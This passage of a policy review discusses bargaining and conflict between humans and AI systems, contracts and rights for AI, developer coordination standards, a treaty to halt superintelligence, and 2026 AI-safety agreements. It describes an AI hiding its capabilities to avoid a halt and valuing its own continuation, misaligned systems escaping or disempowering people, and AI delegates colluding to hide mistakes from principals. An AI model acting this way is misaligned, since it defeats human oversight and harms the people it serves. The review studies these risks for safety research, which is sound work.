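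The lack of limits is a good reason to expect a war to be terrible, but a weaker reason to expect one to start. A more destructive war widens the bargaining range, so the lack of limits could help deter one. It would still make a small clash more likely to escalate. AI systems trained on human writing would also know the conventions people use to limit wars, even if some don't fit AI systems.

Goldstein suggests testing AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, and creating some of the missing boundaries. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publish a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if AI systems attacked that city. Such a list would be credible only if people could still reach those clusters.

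### When AI systems no longer need people

A deal between people and AI systems could be peaceful and still leave people worse off than they were before AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI, because AI systems might outbid them for land and energy without violence.

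In Mohseni's model, people and AI systems divide a fixed supply of resources. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without human help. Let *γ* be the damage people could do if talks failed, as a fraction of the same output. Finally, let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI. An AI population that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if

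*x*<sub>h</sub> < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only 20% of them. If AI could produce 70% of its output alone and people can do no damage, it will give up at most 30% to keep their help, which covers the 20% they need. If it could produce 90% alone, it will give up at most 10% for their help, so people would need to be able to destroy more than another 10% of its output. If it doesn't need people at all, they would need to be able to destroy more than 20%. But as AI produces more, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output.

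Meeting the condition makes a good deal for people possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI population that depended completely on people could still pay them just enough to keep them working if its bargaining position were very strong.

Once AI doesn't need people and they can't damage it, their welfare depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni represents this as a weight from 0 to 1 on human welfare, with the rest on the AI's own goals. The weight must then be at least *κx*<sub>h</sub>/(*κx*<sub>h</sub> + *b*), where *κ* is what AI can produce with all the resources and *b* is people's welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.2, the minimum weight is 0.76 when *κ* is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. These figures depend on the units, but the minimum approaches 1 if AI finds ever more uses for resources while people's needs stay the same. If human productivity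 rises as fast as AI's, alignment doesn't have to be near-perfect.

The model also helps explain why AI capabilities may be hard to measure. Suppose people would halt development if they knew that a system was highly capable. A capable system will then hide its abilities if it loses little enough by doing so, whether or not it is aligned, because even an aligned system may value being allowed to continue. In the earlier section on disclosure, strong parties had a reason to prove their strength because it won them better offers, but here such proof would lead people to halt development. Mohseni therefore recommends against basing decisions to halt on capability alone.

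Competition between AI systems could also reduce alignment over time. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of what they have, misaligned systems lose 15% on average, which is less than aligned systems give up. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, the misaligned ones eventually displace the aligned ones.

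Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will need people less and have less to fear from them as it becomes more capable. Matthew Barnett has argued that a system that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the system could get all it wanted without taking what they have, but doubts that a system with unlimited uses for resources could do that.

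### Contracts with AI systems

Current law treats AI systems as property, so a developer can delete or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this puts people and misaligned AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Attacks include people shutting a system down and the system permanently disempowering people. A right not to be shut down would not reliably solve the problem. People would give up more by honoring it as the system became more powerful, so the system would expect them to withdraw it. A contract not to attack would also fail, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

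Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. If it didn't receive the computing time, it could go to court. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce and would give both sides a reason to keep the other around.

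In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking at the start. Attacking is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. But peaceful trade is now also an equilibrium, and it is worth more to both sides.

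This calculation values distant trades as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If the value of each successive trade falls by more than 0.06%, the total never reaches 5,000. With one trade a day, that limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year. A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect, so a system that expects its developer to replace it within a year has little reason to value long-term trade.

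For contracts to prevent conflict, people must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems might still pay people to maintain data centres even if the systems could do it better, because the systems' time would be worth more elsewhere. Mohseni objects that such work helps people only if it is worth more to AI than the resources people need to live as well as before. Once it isn't, the system has no reason to respect people's rights, and only another AI that cares about people or a constraint inside the system itself could enforce them. Contracts could therefore prevent conflict for a time, but they cannot replace alignment.

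Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, since these could upset the balance of power. They also argue that letting AI systems own property would make it possible to punish them, because a system that owns nothing and expects to be deleted anyway has nothing more to lose.

### Promises a developer can be held to

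A developer could offer a system a deal without waiting for the law to change. Suppose a system has secretly acquired goals of its own. It thinks it has a 10% chance of escaping, which would be worth 100 to it, and that it will get nothing if it doesn't escape. Its developer promises it resources worth 20 if it reveals its goals instead. The system does better by accepting if it thinks the developer is more than 50% likely to keep its word.

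Under current law, the system couldn't sue if the developer broke this promise. The developer could make the promise more binding by putting the money in a trust, with independent trustees who must spend it as agreed. People could then hold the developer to the promise on the system's behalf.

The system would still have trouble checking that the trust existed. Its developer may control everything it reads and remembers, and developers often test systems in invented situations, so an offer to a misaligned system could easily be a trap. A record of keeping such promises would help, but a developer could fabricate that too. Outside parties could vouch for the offer only if the system could be sure it was hearing from them. Mohseni considers the reverse problem, in which people need promises from AI systems. People can get these most easily while they can still halt development, because the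 systems would have more bargaining power later.

Another objection is that legal standing for AI systems could obscure human responsibility. If a system signs a contract and causes harm, its developer might blame the system, which may not have enough money to pay for the damage. The law could prevent this by keeping developers liable for their systems' actions too. Salib and Goldstein welcome rules that hold people accountable for misusing AI, but argue that such rules will not be enough once systems can operate without human oversight. Their argument supports adding duties for AI systems, but it does not justify removing the duties of the people who build them.

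### Cooperation against the principals

AI systems that are good at cooperating with each other could also cooperate against the people they act for. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge this risk but leave it out of their analysis. For example, if the AI systems handling a deal for two companies both made costly mistakes, they could agree to hide the mistakes from the companies.

Some remedies in earlier sections could make such cooperation easier. Two delegates that can verify each other's code can also trust each other to keep a secret from their principals. A sealed environment that deletes the record of a negotiation protects trade secrets, but it could also destroy evidence of collusion. Principals could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what the environment may release and letting an independent monitor check the record before it is deleted. Mohseni's work suggests that the monitor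 should not be another copy of the systems it is watching.

Goldstein proposes using AI systems with very different designs to make it harder for them to act together against people. But those differences could also make it harder for delegates to understand one another when their principals want them to cooperate.

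## What developers and states could agree on

Delegates are more likely to understand one another if their developers have agreed in advance how the delegates should bargain. Torges describes two ways to do this. Developers could build *compatible systems*, separate systems with agreed features that prevent conflict between them, or a *joint system*, a single system that replaces the ones they would have built in competition.

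Torges expects developers to agree more easily than their future systems would, because developers don't yet know who would gain from which arrangement. Suppose developers A and B must choose between two standards, X and Y, for settling disputes between their systems. One standard will give A 60 and B 40, and the other will do the reverse, but neither developer knows yet which is which. If they choose different standards, their systems clash and both get nothing.

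If both know which standard favours whom, they have the same problem as the two friends who prefer different concerts. If neither knows, each standard is worth 50 on average to both of them, so they only have to pick the same one, which they can do by talking. Partial ignorance also helps. If A is 60% sure that X favours it, A values X at 52 and Y at 48, so it would lose only 4 by accepting Y, compared with 20 if it were certain.

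Human psychology may make agreement easier still. Torges expects people to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a larger share of an astronomical gain, whereas an AI system might weigh the two more evenly. Torges also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know the best available deals hold out for the one they prefer, while those who don't know them have to explore the options together. Negotiators who explore may settle for less than they could have had, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate.

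### What developers can already foresee

Companies sometimes know which of them an agreement would favor. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of AI progress. Critics immediately asked who would benefit. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

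Slowing every company equally tends to keep them in their current order, so each can guess whether it would gain. Companies would find it much harder to guess who would gain from a bargaining standard, because that depends on which disputes their systems get into years later. Torges's argument is therefore stronger for bargaining standards than for limits on development speed.

Developers may not stay ignorant of who would gain from a standard. A developer could have its current models act out thousands of disputes under each proposed standard and see which one favors the developer. Ignorance also has a drawback, since developers who can't predict who would gain from a standard may not be able to predict whether it would prevent conflict.

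### A game between two developers

Torges tests the argument with a simple model in which two developers understand the problem, have the technical means to solve it, and can coordinate at no cost. They still prefer different arrangements, so they are in a Bach or Stravinsky game, where both players want to coordinate but disagree about which option to choose. The result depends on the order in which they move.

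If one developer moves first and the other sees its choice, they coordinate. With the payoffs from the first section, the follower gets 2 by matching the leader and nothing by refusing. A developer can also become the leader by publicly binding itself to a standard, as long as its rival doesn't bind itself to a different one.

If they move at the same time, they may or may not coordinate, like the two friends when they choose a concert independently.

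If the two developers play repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out. Over ten rounds, a developer that gives in immediately gets 10 × 2 = 20. If it refuses for one round and its rival then gives in, it gets 9 × 3 = 27. Even if the rival takes three rounds to give in, it gets 7 × 3 = 21. But if both developers hold out, both get nothing until one gives in. A round could be one generation of AI systems, and a clash between later generations might leave no further rounds.

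In a close race, each developer has to choose its system's design before it can see the other's choice, as in a simultaneous-move game. Torges concludes that coordination is nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead. But that developer may be on its way to a decisive advantage, which would make an agreement less important.

Companies sometimes follow a competitor's lead. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This was easy to agree to because OpenAI didn't have to accept a standard that favoured Anthropic in disputes between the two companies.

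Torges also argues that an agreement on compatible features would largely enforce itself, because a developer that broke it would cause clashes that hurt both sides. This is true if the developers only have to choose between X and Y, but not if one of them can secretly build a tougher system. In the earlier game, a rigid device got 60 against a flexible one, while a flexible device in its place would have got 50. A developer could therefore gain by promising a flexible system and building a rigid one, so its rivals would need some way to inspect the system. Torges acknowledges other ways an agreement could fail, such as a change of leadership at one of the companies.

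Systems might also become compatible without any agreement. Developers could notice that their early systems interact badly and adjust later versions until the problem goes away, but this works only if the early failures are small and the developers have time to learn from them. Or one company might sell a bargaining module good enough that everyone installs it.

### What a standard could contain

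Developers probably can't agree directly on their systems' starting beliefs or ideas of fairness, because a neural network doesn't store these in a form that anyone can easily read or edit. Torges suggests that they agree on how they train their systems instead, including the rewards and the training environments. Torges's more specific examples include:

- a formula for combining the principals' interests, which the systems would jointly maximise, and rules for recognising and punishing departures from it
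- a procedure for high-stakes disputes, covering how to merge the two systems' accounts of the situation and which fairness rule to apply to the result
- common instructions for the people who approve or reject a system's behaviour during training
- written guidelines for how the systems themselves should behave in high-stakes bargaining

Written guidelines are now the easiest of these to try, because current systems take instructions in ordinary language. In the supply negotiations described earlier, the level of patience specified in the prompt largely determined how the models divided the gains. But the crisis simulations suggest that a model can seem restrained until it faces a deadline, so developers would need to test the guidelines under pressure.

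Developers would argue most over how to combine the principals' interests, because any formula for doing so determines who gets what. They might start instead with a safe Pareto improvement, which would let each developer keep its own idea of fairness.

### Several systems or one

A joint system would avoid bargaining between its members' systems altogether, but it has other drawbacks:

| | Compatible systems | Joint system |
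|---|---|---|
| **Conflict prevented** | Clashes become less likely, but the systems still bargain | Members' systems no longer bargain, but outsiders' systems can still clash with the joint one |
| **Ease of reneging** | A developer can retrain its system after signing | A member that leaves has to rebuild or take what it shared |
| **Transaction costs** | Developers must negotiate a technical standard, but need little shared administration | Members need a shared administration, and costs rise quickly with their number |
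| **Concentration of power** | Several developers keep systems of their own | One project controls the most capable system |

Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and maintaining it. Torges thinks they weakly favour compatible systems over a joint one, and knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve this kind of coordination problem. Rivals usually agree on standards instead. Torges still considers a joint system preferable overall, especially in a close race, because it would also end the race between its members. A few private developers who appreciated the stakes might build one, but Torges is more pessimistic about competing states.

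The risk of concentrating power weakens the case for a joint system. If the members build a system that none of them can control, they will have no comparable system to defend themselves with. A small group could also gain power over everyone else if the members do control it. The members would have to agree on what the system should do, so they would have to settle the dispute over fair shares themselves instead of leaving it to separate AI systems. That would be safer, because they could settle it before anyone deployed the system.

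European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because none could afford the facilities alone and all wanted to stop their scientists leaving. The leading AI companies can each pay for their own systems, so they don't have the same financial reason to merge. CERN also seems to have built trust in post-war Europe, but Torges doubts that the prospect of building trust would persuade states to combine their AI laboratories, because AI is strategically much more important.

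In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb. Britain lacked the capacity to build one alone, and the Americans expected British scientists to be useful. The agreement is a poor precedent for a joint project between the main rivals, because the two countries were allies fighting a common enemy. It also shows that such a project may not bind its members firmly. In 1946, the US Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

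OpenAI's "assist clause" comes closest to what Torges has in mind. In its 2018 charter, the company promised that if a sufficiently careful and well-intentioned project was close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Torges believes the clause was meant to prevent a dangerous race. But this was one company's promise, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified. In a close race, each company could sincerely believe that it was the more responsible one and that the other should assist it.

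### What antitrust law allows

Competition law limits what companies can agree on. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, American courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers such agreements. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

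American officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already discussed safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so.

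Woodward referred to a 2014 policy statement that lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement is a useful model for reporting dangerous behaviour by AI systems, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Those agreements would do the most to slow a race between companies.

A bargaining standard could raise antitrust concerns, depending on what it covers. A shared procedure for avoiding threats looks like a safety measure. But if rival companies' sales agents all used the same rule for dividing gains with customers, a court might treat this as price fixing. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting the standard to threats and destructive disputes, and leaving prices out of it. A merger to build a joint system would raise separate antitrust questions.

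### Tests and rules that cross company lines

Developers could find incompatible systems by having them interact before release. Torges suggests tournaments between laboratories, or a rule that every new system must first interact with existing ones in a closed environment. Either would expose failures that do not appear when systems are trained separately.

Requiring new AI systems to pass a test against existing ones prevents clashes, but it rewards whichever developer releases first, so Torges warns that it could intensify the race. If the first system on the market always claims 60 out of 100, a newcomer must learn to accept 40 to pass. Regulators could weaken the incentive to release first by requiring the older system to adapt as well.

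A standards body could run such tests. Torges mentions existing organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization, and notes that parties can trade concessions in a forum that handles several issues at once. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If only the largest developers write its standards, smaller companies will have the same objection Gomez made to Amodei's plan.

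Most deals between delegates will involve ordinary businesses that have no influence over how developers train the models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote a framework for the Australian government that sorts these deployments by how much common authority stands over the agents:

- Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them.
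- Under **federated governance**, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules.
- In **open environments**, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

The framework matters for preventing conflict because the available remedies depend on the setting. A company can rewrite two of its own agents that keep clashing. An online marketplace could require agents to identify themselves and could expel one that makes threats. On the open internet, nobody can expel an agent, so safety depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

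*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out related priorities. These include deliberately attacking groups of agents to find weaknesses, building ways to identify agents and trace their actions, and sharing reports of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. The document also lists "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing agents, but describes methods for multi-agent systems as still a subject of research. A company that wanted to comply with that principle would therefore have less established practice to copy than in some other areas.

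### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A much more drastic proposal would stop the race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a draft treaty at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The institute expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

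The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or that undermines verification. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it necessary, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could produce the capability that requires 10<sup>24</sup> today. Anyone could then reach the banned level of capability with a run too small for the treaty to monitor.

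Verification would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments find existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. They track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them.
3. Owners move any large group of chips into a monitored facility. The limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
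4. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of this work.
5. Governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect banned research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

If a country broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project. Disruption would carry some of the dangers of deterrence by sabotage.

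Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty has drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. But Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps ten people or fewer in control of it. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

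A verified halt to the development of more advanced AI would remove one strong motive for preventive war, the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. It would not stop existing AI systems from making threats or incompatible demands.

The treaty may also already be too late in its present form. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do much of the work of developing AI, governments will have to control how people run these systems as well as how they train them. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build its own successors has driven a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need the more invasive controls this draft tries to avoid.

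### What governments and companies did in 2026

Diplomats have so far produced mostly non-binding texts. The G20 group of large economies adopted AI principles in 2019 (Turobov, 2025, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*). In 2023, 28 nations, including the United States and China, promised to work towards shared responsibility for AI risks (Star Tribune, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). Their promise, known as the Bletchley Declaration, contained no binding rules.

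The agreements of 2026 are more specific, though still voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by then. In November, six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in which the companies promise some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns when systems go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed.

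The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. These steps could address a weakness in the simulated nuclear crises, where models never told their rivals that an escalation was accidental. A rival may not believe such a message on its own, but might if it came with agreed forms of evidence, such as system logs.

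In November, Trump and Xi went further, agreeing that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involvement" could mean anything from planning the operation to pressing a button when an AI system recommends it, and neither side can easily tell which the other has chosen. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) does not report what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

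The British plan is still a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can direct AI systems, notice when they go wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
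- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait until late 2027 to act. He may struggle to get American support for binding rules. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

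The four guardrails cover the relationship between AI systems and the people responsible for them, but not how systems acting for different states should deal with one another. Two governments could meet all four and still deploy AI systems that make conflicting demands. The institute's standards would be a natural place to add tests of how rival systems interact or a procedure for high-stakes disputes.

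### Whether coordination is easier than it looks

*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) questions the common view that rivals can't coordinate to stop building more dangerous AI. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses an enormous risk, and they are among the most powerful and capable people in the world. Grace asks what would stop them from arranging a pause if they all wanted one. They could work out how to verify it and approach China's leader, who presumably doesn't want a catastrophe either.

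Events since Grace wrote this in April support part of the argument. All four men spoke in favour of slower development in September, and six companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei published his essay. Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings that autumn. Getting the right people to talk was evidently not the main obstacle.

However, they agreed only to relatively undemanding measures. The auditors, the incident channel and the declarations don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The clearest slowdown was one company's own decision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

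In the same statement, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's benefits, thinks companies can build it safely, and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. The first two reasons have nothing to do with coordination. If the leaders don't want to pause, the lack of a pause is weak evidence that they couldn't arrange one.

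The fear of authoritarian states is a coordination problem, and Grace's argument is less convincing here. Scher and colleagues have worked out in some detail how rivals could verify a halt, but their plan depends on inspections, intelligence services and control over chip factories, which four executives can't provide.

Each developer could publish a commitment to pause if others do, naming the rivals that would have to join and the evidence it would require. Hassabis came close to this in January when he said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. To turn such statements into a binding agreement, companies would need assurance that it was legal, which American officials have not yet given.
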